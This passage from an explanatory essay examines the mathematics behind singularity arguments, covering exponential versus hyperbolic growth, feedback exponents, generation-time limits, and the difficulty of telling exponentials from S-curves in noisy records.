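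A better test would ask forecasters for the growth rate they assume as well as the level they expect. Suppose one forecaster thinks a capability will double every year for ten years and end up at ten times its present level. Ten doublings would multiply it by 1,024, so this contradicts their own assumption, and the bias is a plausible reason. Another forecaster also expects a tenfold rise, but thinks each doubling will take longer than the last. That forecast may be badly wrong, but it contains no mistake about compounding. An institute that records only the expected level can't distinguish between these two forecasters.

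### Citing the bias against doubters

It is a fallacy to answer doubts about a coming technological singularity by saying that people can't grasp exponential growth, as is sometimes done. Schonger and Sele could call a low estimate an error because they had decided that cases would grow by 26% a day for 30 days. Ciccione and colleagues knew which of their charts were exponential because they had generated the data. Their results concern what people do when growth is exponential. Nobody has set the growth of a real technology in advance, so a low forecast is an error only if the technology turns out to grow as fast as the forecast's critic says.

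When growth is not exponential, correcting for the bias makes a forecast worse. Someone who has heard about the bias and sees 1, 2, 4 may confidently predict 1,024 after ten steps. If the process was quadratic, that is about eighteen times too high, and a guess made without knowing about the bias might well have been closer.

Anyone who makes this reply also assumes that they have escaped the error themselves. In the Swiss experiment, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought that most other participants would underestimate the faster disease, but most of them underestimated it too.

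The bias is relevant to people who accept a growth rate but doubt the level it leads to. A short calculation can settle that disagreement. Doubting that the growth rate will last is a claim about the technology, and answering it requires measurements of the technology's past growth and reasons to think the growth will continue.

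## Growth that shortens its own doubling time

Steady compound growth can carry a quantity past a threshold, but it gives no reason to expect the growth rate to rise. The singularity argument therefore also needs its third premise, that capability feeds back into its own improvement, so the growth rate rises as capability increases.

### Compound interest folded on itself

The online reply that described this feedback as "compound interest folded on itself" starts with a researcher who improves computers by 10% a year, which is ordinary compounding. The example then changes so that the researcher's mind runs on those computers. The first 10% gain takes a year and also makes the researcher 10% faster, so the second takes 1/1.1 of a year, or about 11 months. The third takes about 10 months, and each later gain takes 1/1.1 as long as the one before.

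After n gains the level A is 1.1^n, if it started at 1. The time elapsed is

$$t = 1 + \frac{1}{1.1} + \frac{1}{1.1^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{1.1^{n-1}} = 11\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.1^n}\right) = 11\left(1 - \frac{1}{A}\right)$$

The steps add up to less than 11 years however many there are, because the total closes in on 11 without reaching it. Solving for A gives the level at each date:

$$A(t) = \frac{11}{11 - t}$$

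| Year | Steady 10% a year | Each gain faster than the last | Time until the faster curve next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.5 years |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 4.5 years |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.83 | 3 years |
| 8 | 2.14 | 3.67 | 18 months |
| 10 | 2.59 | 11 | 6 months |
| 10.9 | 2.83 | 110 | 18 days |
| 11 | 2.85 | no value | |

Under steady growth the level doubles every 7.3 years. On the faster curve, each doubling takes half the time left until year 11. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date if the formula is taken literally. Both researchers gain 10% per round of work, and the columns differ only because the rounds differ in length.

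### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which Chalmers quotes, gives a version with doublings. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers experience time. Two years after AI systems match human researchers, their speed doubles. They now do two years' work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes a year, the next six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years. At each doubling the speed is 4/(4 − t) times the original, the same formula as before with 4 in place of 11.

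The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made this argument in 1985. Chalmers calls it the speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, because machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would go to infinity within the same four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics rule this out, though they may still allow machines far faster and more intelligent than humans.

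Yudkowsky (1996) summarized the argument in a few lines on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists, in reply to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky answered that faster hardware alone would more than offset any such difficulty. Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years.

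Hanson's objection about subjective years is hard to answer from the historical record. Human researchers have always thought at roughly the same speed, so a doubling every two calendar years was also a doubling every two subjective years. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) grants that the measurements fit both descriptions equally well. He prefers the subjective one because he thinks research causes the progress, rather than the passing of calendar time.

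The same essay tests whether feedback is strong enough to change the shape of a curve by adding to the total and seeing whether its rate of growth changes. Suppose someone buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the rest of their income. The bond raises their earnings once. If they find another $10,000, they spend that too, and their earning power doesn't change. Someone who invests half of any money they find would earn more from then on.

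Yudkowsky applies this to the chip maker Intel. If its engineers received computers from ten years in the future, he guesses, the next doubling might take seventeen months instead of eighteen. A commenter disputed this guess because chip design depends on computer simulation. If the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips, chips from six doublings ahead would make all their work 64 times as fast. A technical obstacle that would have delayed them for ten years would then delay them for about eight weeks. Yudkowsky says this is not a realistic forecast, partly because it considers only faster minds, not better ones.

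Another post to the mailing list, headed *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, correctly objected that if everybody thinks ten times as fast, progress is no faster in subjective time. The researcher in the 11-year example gains 10% per subjective year for ever and never experiences infinite growth. Growth is explosive only in calendar time, for people whose thinking has not sped up. These are the people meant when a technological singularity is defined as progress too fast for people to follow.

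### The feedback exponent

Both examples are cases of a more general equation, which Ord takes from the economics of growth:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The power r is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of kA^(r−1), which is multiplied by 2^(r−1) each time the level doubles. When r is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When r is 2, the rate doubles each time the level does, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

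To solve the equation for r other than 1, put everything involving A on one side, A^(−r) dA = k dt, and integrate from the starting level A₀:

$$A(t) = \left[A_0^{1-r} - (r-1)kt\right]^{-1/(r-1)}$$

For r above 1, the bracket shrinks as time passes. When it reaches zero the formula divides by zero, at the date

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,kA_0^{\,r-1}} = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,g_0}$$

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. The 11-year example has r = 2 and an initial continuous growth rate of 1/11, or about 9.1% a year, which gives 11 years as it should. The table keeps that initial rate and varies only the exponent.

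| r | Each doubling takes | Kind of growth | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long as the last | Straight line | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | Quadratic | Never |
| 1 | The same time | Exponential | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | Hyperbolic | 110 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | Hyperbolic | 22 years |
| 2 | Half as long | Hyperbolic | 11 years |
| 3 | A quarter as long | Hyperbolic | 5.5 years |

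The date of the singularity depends heavily on r when r is close to 1. Even if today's growth rate is known exactly, an r somewhere between 1.1 and 1.5 puts the singularity anywhere from 22 to 110 years away. If r might also be 0.9, we can't tell whether there will be a finite-time singularity.

Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case of this equation, because it requires r to be exactly 1. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, similarly criticizes theories that assumed constant returns to capital, which he calls very nonrobust. Under that assumption, doubling an economy's capital doubles its output, so capital grows exponentially if people invest a fixed share of output. If returns are slightly higher, growth becomes hyperbolic, and if they are slightly lower, it slows.

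This is an argument for a singularity only if we assume that feedback follows a power of A. Under that assumption, if r is almost certainly not 1 and growth isn't slowing, then r must be above 1 and infinity must lie ahead.

### Rising growth rates that never reach infinity

Ord replaces kA^r with any function f(A) that stays positive, so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), just as driving a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed. Adding up these times over every level from the start to infinity gives the date at which the formula becomes infinite:

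$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If the integral of 1/f(A) is finite, there is a finite-time singularity. In the 11-year example, f(A) is A²/11 and the integral from 1 to infinity is 11. For exponential growth, f(A) is kA and the integral is infinite, because every doubling takes the same time and there are infinitely many of them. The integral depends on f at every level of A, however high, so measurements over a limited range can't show whether it is finite.

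Growth is faster than exponential if its doubling times keep shrinking, but it reaches infinity in a finite time only if they shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. If successive doublings take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum is 2 years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit. It takes 12,367 doublings to pass ten years, by which time the increase is enormous but still finite. Ord recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec found the same dividing line when he worked on Solomonoff's model. There is a singularity if machine speed rises with the square of the generation number, but not if it rises only in proportion to that number, so that the hundredth generation is a hundred times as fast as the first.

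Ord's main example of growth between the exponential and the hyperbolic is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

Here the growth rate is log A, which rises slowly as A rises. The solution is A₀^(e^t), an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Suppose such a quantity starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every ten years. It reaches 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty, 100 million after thirty and 10 quadrillion after forty. The number of zeros grows exponentially, so the quantity is finite at every date.

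Ord suggests that an equation like this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as A grows, in proportion to the logarithm of A. He later discovered that Kurzweil had preferred the same equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Although Kurzweil is known for predicting a technological singularity, he thought a mathematical one unlikely because he couldn't see how infinite knowledge would come from a finite world.

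Few functions lie in this gap. Raising log A to any power above 1 brings the infinity back, and a small loss of research productivity could slow growth to exponential or below. Even so, a rising growth rate does not prove that growth is hyperbolic. Ord describes a capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, the level follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite.

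### How long one round takes

These equations all describe improvement as continuous, but people and machines improve things in steps. Ord compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to notice, and a smooth curve describes them well enough, but a round of AI development may take months or years.

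Ord calls the length of one round of improvement the "generation time". If it is fixed, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) shows how much difference this makes, using a model economy with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. Each input starts at 1. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, so output is the square of the inputs' shared level. Each generation, every input rises by the amount of the previous output. In the first generation, the inputs go from 1 to 2 and output goes from 1 to 4. In the second, the inputs rise by 4 to reach 6, and output rises to 36.

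Three more generations take the inputs to 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442. In the last generation alone, the inputs double almost eleven times. Their doubling time shrinks toward zero, but they remain finite after any number of generations. In the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², the inputs become infinite at the end of the first generation, when those in the stepwise version have only doubled.

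So a doubling time that shrinks toward zero doesn't guarantee that the level ever becomes infinite. Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, the level becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an unlimited one. Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies the level, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years, but it never becomes infinite because the round times have no finite sum. If instead the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to the level, there is a singularity after about a century.

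The 11-year example meets both conditions, since its rounds add up to 11 years and its gains have no limit. But its rounds must eventually last a day, then a second, then a billionth of a second. Suppose instead that every round includes a test that takes a month however fast the researcher thinks. At level A a round takes 1/A of a year, so rounds shrink to one month when the level reaches 12, after about ten years and one month. Rounds then stay at one month, so the researcher gains 10% a month and growth is exponential again, with a doubling time of 7.3 months.

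| Year | Steady 10% a year | Rounds shorten without limit | Rounds shorten to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 2.9 | no value | 34 |
| 12 | 3.1 | | 107 |
| 15 | 4.2 | | 3,300 |
| 20 | 6.7 | | 1 million |

With a one-month floor, growth no longer reaches infinity, but it is still explosive in any ordinary sense of the word. A six-month floor takes hold in the middle of year six, at only twice the starting level, and leaves growth at 21% a year, which few people would call a singularity. The length of the slowest step that nobody can shorten matters more here than whether the original formula reaches infinity.

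Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research, speed up as machines take over the work, and settle into a faster exponential. Later it would level off as capability nears some ceiling, making the whole path an S-curve with an acceleration near the start. How far real research can shorten its generation times is an empirical question.

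### Reading the infinity

Roodman quotes Solow's joke that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually exceed any bound, and quite another to say that it "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Exponential growth eventually passes every bound, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. Solow's growth models avoid that kind of explosion by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, such as 1% a year, for reasons outside the model. Roodman objects that this assumes the steady growth the models then produce. It also implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology advances, although richer societies spend more on research. When he lets output feed back into technology as well as everything else, the model usually explodes.

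Roodman's model of world output reaches infinity in 2047, but he doesn't believe that will happen either. One reason he gives is that his equations spread each innovation around the globe instantly, whereas real innovations take time to adopt, and "time lags forestall infinities". Calculating his model economy one generation at a time gives very large numbers but no infinity. This is Ord's argument about generation time, which Roodman reached from economic history.

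He also takes the infinity as a sign that the model becomes inaccurate outside a certain range, where a factor it could safely ignore begins to matter. Newton's laws, for example, work for cars and planets but fail near the speed of light. In the example with the one-month floor, the ignored factor is the test. The formula fails eleven months early, and nothing special happens in year 11.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, go further and say that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", which they compare with a phase transition in physics, such as water turning to steam. That is closer to what people mean by a technological singularity, but the formula doesn't show what the new regime will be. It could be a levelling-off or a collapse. When Roodman adds natural resources that economic activity uses up, output explodes and then plunges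 as the resources run out. The equation that fitted the earlier growth can't be used to predict which outcome will follow, because it leaves out the factor that determines it.

A quantity can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures. Suppose a system fails on 10% of its tasks, and engineers lower that rate by one percentage point a year. After t years, the average number of tasks per failure is 100/(10 − t). This number follows a hyperbola, starting at 10, reaching 100 in year nine and becoming infinite in year ten, when the system has simply stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord borrows the physics term "coordinate singularity" for this kind of infinity, which comes from the choice of measure and disappears under a different one. Taking the logarithm of A, however, would not remove the infinity, because the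 logarithm grows without limit whenever A does.

An abrupt transition also doesn't require growth to reach infinity, or even a growth rate that keeps rising. Ord points out that if AI made all research ten times as fast and then never sped it up further, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. The savings account would double about once a year instead of once a decade. Its curve would still be an ordinary exponential, but society would have a tenth of the time to adjust to each doubling.

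## What a short or noisy record can tell apart

Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and S-curves have different formulas, but a real record is often just a few dozen measurements with errors in them, and several curves often fit it, including a flat line. This makes it hard to tell from such a record whether technology is heading for a singularity, because the answer depends on which curve the growth follows.

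### Slow growth or none

Suppose a quantity grows by 0.1% a year, so that it doubles in about 700 years. Suppose also that each yearly figure is off by about 10%, up or down, and that one year's error has no bearing on the next. In natural logarithms the record is a straight line plus noise:

$$y_t = a + gt + e_t$$

Here g is the growth rate, 0.001, and e_t is the error in year t, with a standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) σ of 0.10. If we fit a line through n yearly points by least squares, the standard error of its slope measures roughly how much noise alone would tilt it. This standard error is σ/√Q, where Q is the sum of the squared distances of the years from the middle year. For consecutive years, Q = n(n² − 1)/12. *Trends in Northern Hemispheric Snow Presence* (2022) uses the same expression in estimating how many weeks of snow cover a place gains or loses per century.

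By a common convention, growth counts as detected when the slope reaches two standard errors. Setting g equal to 2σ/√Q gives

$$Q = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{g}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.2}{0.001}\right)^2 = 40{,}000, \qquad n \approx \sqrt[3]{12 \times 40{,}000} \approx 78 \text{ years}$$

In 78 years the quantity grows by about 8%, less than the typical error in a single year's figure. The line can still show this growth because independent errors largely cancel over a long record. But chance is as likely to lower the estimated slope as to raise it, so after 78 years the estimate is less than two standard errors above zero about half the time. After 103 years this happens about one time in six.

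Many disturbances don't cancel. A war that destroys factories lowers this year's output, and next year's growth starts from the lower level. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare the two kinds of error in a study of technology costs. When shocks accumulate, the record is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + g + n_t$$

After T years, y has changed by gT plus the sum of all T shocks. If each shock has a standard deviation of K, their sum has one of K√T. The estimate of g is the total change divided by T, so its standard error is K/√T. For shocks of 3%,

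$$g = \frac{2K}{\sqrt{T}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \left(\frac{2K}{g}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.06}{0.001}\right)^2 = 3{,}600 \text{ years}$$

The shocks are less than a third the size of the earlier errors, yet the record has to be 46 times as long. Over 3,600 years, growth multiplies the quantity about 37 times, while the accumulated shocks alone would typically multiply or divide it by six. After 78 years, the quantity has more than one chance in three of being lower than when it started. Measuring every month instead of every year wouldn't help, because this estimate of g uses only the first and last values.

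| True growth rate | Years needed, independent 10% errors | Years needed, accumulating 3% shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 | 9 |
| 1% | 17 | 36 |
| 0.5% | 27 | 144 |
| 0.1% | 78 | 3,600 |

Real technologies vary just as much. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year, with yearly shocks of about 2%. The cost of onshore gas pipelines fell at the same average rate, but with shocks of 14%. By the formula for accumulating shocks, detecting the trend would take four years of data for milk and nearly two centuries for pipelines. The data cover 79 years for milk and 14 for pipelines. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 of their 66 technologies, including pipelines, because they showed no statistically significant improvement. Some of the 13 may have been improving anyway.

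Choosing which kind of error to assume is partly a matter of judgement. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Naturally Trendy*, argue that people seldom dispute the size of a trend in records of river flow and air temperature, but that its statistical significance depends on subjective assumptions about the process that generates the noise. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, find that the number of years needed to detect a trend depends strongly on how variable the noise is and how much of each year's noise carries over into the next.

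The third premise of the singularity argument requires the growth rate itself to rise. Suppose the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% halfway through a record with accumulating shocks of K = 3%. The growth estimate for each half has a standard error of K/√(T/2), so the difference between the two has a standard error of 2K/√T. Detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points at two standard errors therefore takes (4K/0.001)², or 14,400 years. A long flat record is compatible with slow compounding, as proponents say, but it is equally compatible with no growth, and it may not show whether growth accelerated.

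### A fast sector inside a slow total

A total can conceal rapid growth even when the measurements are perfect. Take an economy in which one sector accounts for 0.1% of output and grows by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. If the sector's share is s, total growth is 50% × s + 2% × (1 − s), which at the start is 2.05%. Each year the sector grows by a factor of 1.5/1.02, or 1.47, relative to the rest:

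$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 1.47^t$$

| Year | Sector's share of output | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 12 | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| 15 | 25% | 14% |
| 18 | 51% | 26% |

The share passes 10% shortly after year 12, when the total is growing at 6.8%. The bend is real because the growth rate itself rises.

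An economist who saw only total output would have trouble spotting the sector's 50% growth in time. By year 12, output is about 10% higher than if everything had grown at 2%, but 3% annual shocks accumulating over those 12 years would typically move it by as much. Separate accounts for the sector would have shown the 50% growth within a few years of its start, so sector data are more useful than the total for detecting a transition early.

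This economy's total growth rate rises because the faster-growing part becomes a larger share of the total, and it will level off just below 50%. Neither part's own growth rate rises, and nothing in the economy feeds back into its own improvement. A rising growth rate in a total is therefore weak evidence for the third premise of the singularity argument.

The example also assumes that the sector grows about 130-fold in those twelve years without slowing, although most small sectors that grow fast for a year or two don't sustain that growth. It also assumes that the sector's prices don't fall. If each year its output rises by 50% and its prices fall by a third, people spend the same amount on it every year, and its share of total spending shrinks.

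### Exponentials and S-curves

Growth that will soon stop can look much like growth that won't. The standard S-curve is the logistic, which adds a brake to the exponential equation. With L for the ceiling,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{L}\right), \qquad A(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

The growth rate is k(1 − A/L). When the level A is 1% of the ceiling L, the growth rate is 99% of k, and at 10% it is still 90% of k. At the midpoint, t₀, the level is half the ceiling and the growth rate is half of k. The yearly increase is largest there and shrinks afterwards.

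Two quantities start at 1 and at first grow at 7% a year. One keeps growing at that rate, while the other slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000. After 68 years the exponential is at 100 and the S-curve at 91. If each year's figure had an independent 10% error, the bend in the S-curve would amount to about one standard error, too little for anyone to be confident that it was there. After another 34 years the exponential is at 1,000 and the S-curve at 500.

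Over still shorter periods, even an exponential is hard to tell from a straight line, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) notes. After five years, the earlier savings account holds 140, compared with 135 at simple interest.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why early data are of so little use for estimating the ceiling. The data contain a lot of information about k but very little about the brake, which has hardly begun to slow growth. For some brakes, they contain none. Suppose growth stays at its full rate until the quantity reaches half its ceiling and slows only after that. Curves that differ only in their ceilings are then identical below half of the lowest ceiling under consideration, and even an infinite number of perfect measurements in that range couldn't tell them apart.

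A similar problem can arise when different groups adopt a technology at different times. The early figures come from enthusiasts, so if the majority behaves differently, those figures don't show how many people will eventually adopt it.

Fitting a logistic curve still produces an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate is biased. Sandberg and colleagues find that fits made before the midpoint tend to put the midpoint close to the present. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so the fitted ceiling is then about twice the current level, however high the real one is.

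Forecasts of world oil production have long put its peak too early, even though forecasters had plenty of data and were right that the amount of oil is finite. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters, not all of them using fitted S-curves, have gone on predicting an imminent world peak ever since, but as of 2021 production had kept rising. A forecast of COVID-19 infections published in July 2020 also expected growth to end too soon. It predicted about 14 million cases worldwide, and by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

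Forecasts of the ceiling become usable later in the curve. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports about 35,000 fits to simulated data, which he carried out with Alain Debecker. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling is within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence level as 95%. But data covering half the curve extend to the midpoint, where the percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its original value. The simulated data also came from logistic curves, so the error margins don't account for the possibility that the real curve has another shape.

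Modis agrees that fits are biased towards low ceilings whichever program is used. He recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, mentions the stricter view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the curve reaches its midpoint.

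### When growth starts to slow

A visible slowdown does not necessarily mean that growth is coming to an end. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Predictability*, using the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. They modelled an epidemic in which people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another, and fitted the model to official figures up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the lockdown. By then, the number of active cases was still rising, but more slowly than before.

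The model fitted those figures well but left open whether the epidemic would peak. The measures brought it to a peak in 26% of the trajectories compatible with the data and only slowed it in the other 74%. Cases did peak around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% was too low.

The ambiguity arises because confinement bends the curve whether or not it brings the epidemic under control. If it is strict enough, the growth rate eventually falls below zero. If it isn't, the epidemic passes from fast exponential growth to slower exponential growth. Castro and colleagues simulated the second outcome without noise, using typical values from the Spanish fit. In the simulation, the doubling time for cases rose from 1.7 days towards 31 days. Even without noise, a fit to the rising part of the data gave a 3% chance that the epidemic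 was under control, and a wide range of possible trajectories.

The logistic formula can't represent this second case, because it always leads to a ceiling. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) makes the same criticism of the biologist Raymond Pearl, whose logistic forecast of the American population was badly wrong. His choice of a logistic for slowing growth made an upper limit inevitable. But growth can also slow for ever without reaching a ceiling, as when the feedback exponent is below 1. So a slowdown in technological progress rules out a constant growth rate over that period, but it doesn't show where progress will stop.

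### Whether every exponential is an S-curve

Critics of the singularity often say that every exponential turns out to be an S-curve. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student page at Stanford, makes this argument against Kurzweil, citing Modis and Gordon Moore, who said in 2005 that his law could not hold indefinitely. The essay *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* argues that this happens because growth uses up resources, and the resources within reach are finite.

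This is right for any physical quantity in a finite system, but it doesn't tell us when growth will end. If a quantity grows at 7% a year until it is close to its ceiling, it will take about 34 years to reach a ceiling ten times the present level, and about 200 years to reach one a million times the present level. The essay concedes that human growth so far "looks like a flat line" beside what is physically possible. A technological singularity requires capability to pass some threshold, which can happen on an S-curve if the threshold is below the ceiling. A critic who objects that growth is finite therefore has to name the resource that runs out and estimate when. The Stanford page accepts that a ceiling needs a specific explanation and suggests several, including physical constraints and the complexity of the human mind.

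A succession of S-curves can also add up to an exponential. Suppose a new technology arrives every 34 years, with a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Each follows its own S-curve, which is steeper than the long-run trend. If this has been going on for a long time, the total increases tenfold every 34 years, or by an average of 7% a year. On a logarithmic chart, the total is a wavy line around a straight one. Someone who fits an S-curve to the newest technology may estimate its ceiling correctly and still underestimate the total 34 years later by a factor of ten.

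*Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) finds a large, textbook-like S-curve in energy data, followed by a recent deviation caused by shale oil, whose production follows its own S-curve. *Forecasting* also shows two logistic steps in the early spread of COVID-19 in America, between March and July 2020.

Stacking explains how growth can outlast every technology that contributes to it, but it is a poor basis for prediction. Each extra S-curve adds three adjustable numbers, so enough curves can fit almost any rising record after the fact. Long-run average growth depends on how soon the next curve arrives and how high it goes, which the completed curves don't determine. The total grows faster than exponentially if successive technologies arrive at ever shorter intervals, and levels off if no new one arrives.

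### Changing the unit

The same record can have a different shape in different units. If the power of a sound grows by 7% a year, its level rises in a straight line, by 0.29 decibels a year, because the decibel is a logarithmic unit. The Elo scale for chess ratings is similar. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. If a player gains 50 points a year, their rating rises in a straight line, while their odds against an opponent of fixed strength double every 2.4 years.

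A percentage score can make exponential growth look like saturation. Suppose the odds of answering a question correctly, p/(1 − p), grow exponentially. Solving for p gives 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), which is the logistic curve. The curve flattens near 100% because of the scoring, while the odds keep growing at the same rate. Time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI system can complete, have no built-in maximum.

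Inverting a measure has an equally strong effect. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013. At exactly that rate, 85% of the fall in dollars per watt comes in the first half of the period, so the chart seems to level off. If the same data are plotted as watts per dollar, they rise about thirtyfold and the chart seems to take off, because 85% of the increase comes in the second half.

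Fitting a curve to cumulative totals can also change the forecast. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue since the company began, and got very different forecasts. Quarterly revenue levels off in the first, as it would for a permanent institution, but eventually falls to zero in the second, as it would for a product that has filled its market. He preferred the second because he thought Microsoft was filling a niche that might already be half full. That was a judgement about the company, which he could not have got from the fit.

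Sometimes the unit being priced changes over the years. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in every decade, though Farmer and Lafond point out that making it more cleanly and safely has added to its cost. Televisions, however, have improved more than their prices show. Farmer and Lafond kept such cases because excluding every questionable one would have left little data.

The feedback exponent depends on the unit as well. If a capability A follows dA/dt = kA^r and someone measures B = A^p instead, with p above zero, then

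$$\frac{dB}{dt} = pk\,B^{\,1 + (r-1)/p}$$

With r = 2 and p = 2, the exponent becomes 1.5. An exponent that was above 1 stays above 1, and the date of the infinity doesn't change, because B's growth rate is p times A's.

Any quantity that rises continuously can be plotted as a straight line on one scale and as an exponential curve on another, so the shape is informative only if there is a reason for choosing the scale. "Twice as much" has a plain meaning for money, people and watts, but no agreed meaning for intelligence. A claim that machine intelligence grows exponentially therefore needs a measure tied to something people care about, such as how long a given piece of research takes.

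### Testing a curve

A forecaster who proposes a curve should also say what kind of errors to expect around it. Otherwise every curve fits, because any discrepancy can be counted as error. The assumption about errors should match the process being modeled. In Roodman's model of world output, for example, random shocks affect later growth.

The next check is on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted curve. If the curve is right and the errors are independent, the residuals scatter without a pattern. An exponential fitted to an S-curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the data lie below it at both ends and above it in the middle. Faster-than-exponential growth produces the opposite pattern. But accumulating shocks also produce long runs on one side of the line, even when the underlying growth is exponential. A pattern in the residuals therefore shows that something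 in the model is wrong, but not whether it is the curve or the assumption of independent errors.

A close fit is not enough to choose between curves. The exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic always fits at least as closely as the best exponential, even when growth has no ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues quote Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known processes and concluded in 1998 that measures of fit alone were inadequate for identifying the right model.

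It is better to see how well each curve predicts data that played no part in fitting it. Farmer and Lafond did this for the 53 technologies that showed significant improvement. They went back to each possible date in the record, estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. For independent shocks, and apart from a correction for small samples, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

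$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where m is the number of yearly changes used. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having misjudged the trend.

The errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Allowing each shock to carry over partly into the next year removed most of the difference. For solar modules, that change raises the estimated chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price from about 1% to about 5%. At the longest horizons, technologies tended to improve slightly less than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

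These results probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using each one's full record. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies would keep improving.

Tests on past data also can't detect a ceiling or a feedback that hasn't yet had any effect. A forecaster needs knowledge of the process to anticipate either one. Sandberg and colleagues tried to measure how much such knowledge helps. They took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, drew five noisy points from before its midpoint and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the correct rate. But the spread increased from 0.14 to 0.19, so knowing the growth rate removed most of the bias without making any single estimate more reliable. The calculation also assumed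 that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

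## World population and output

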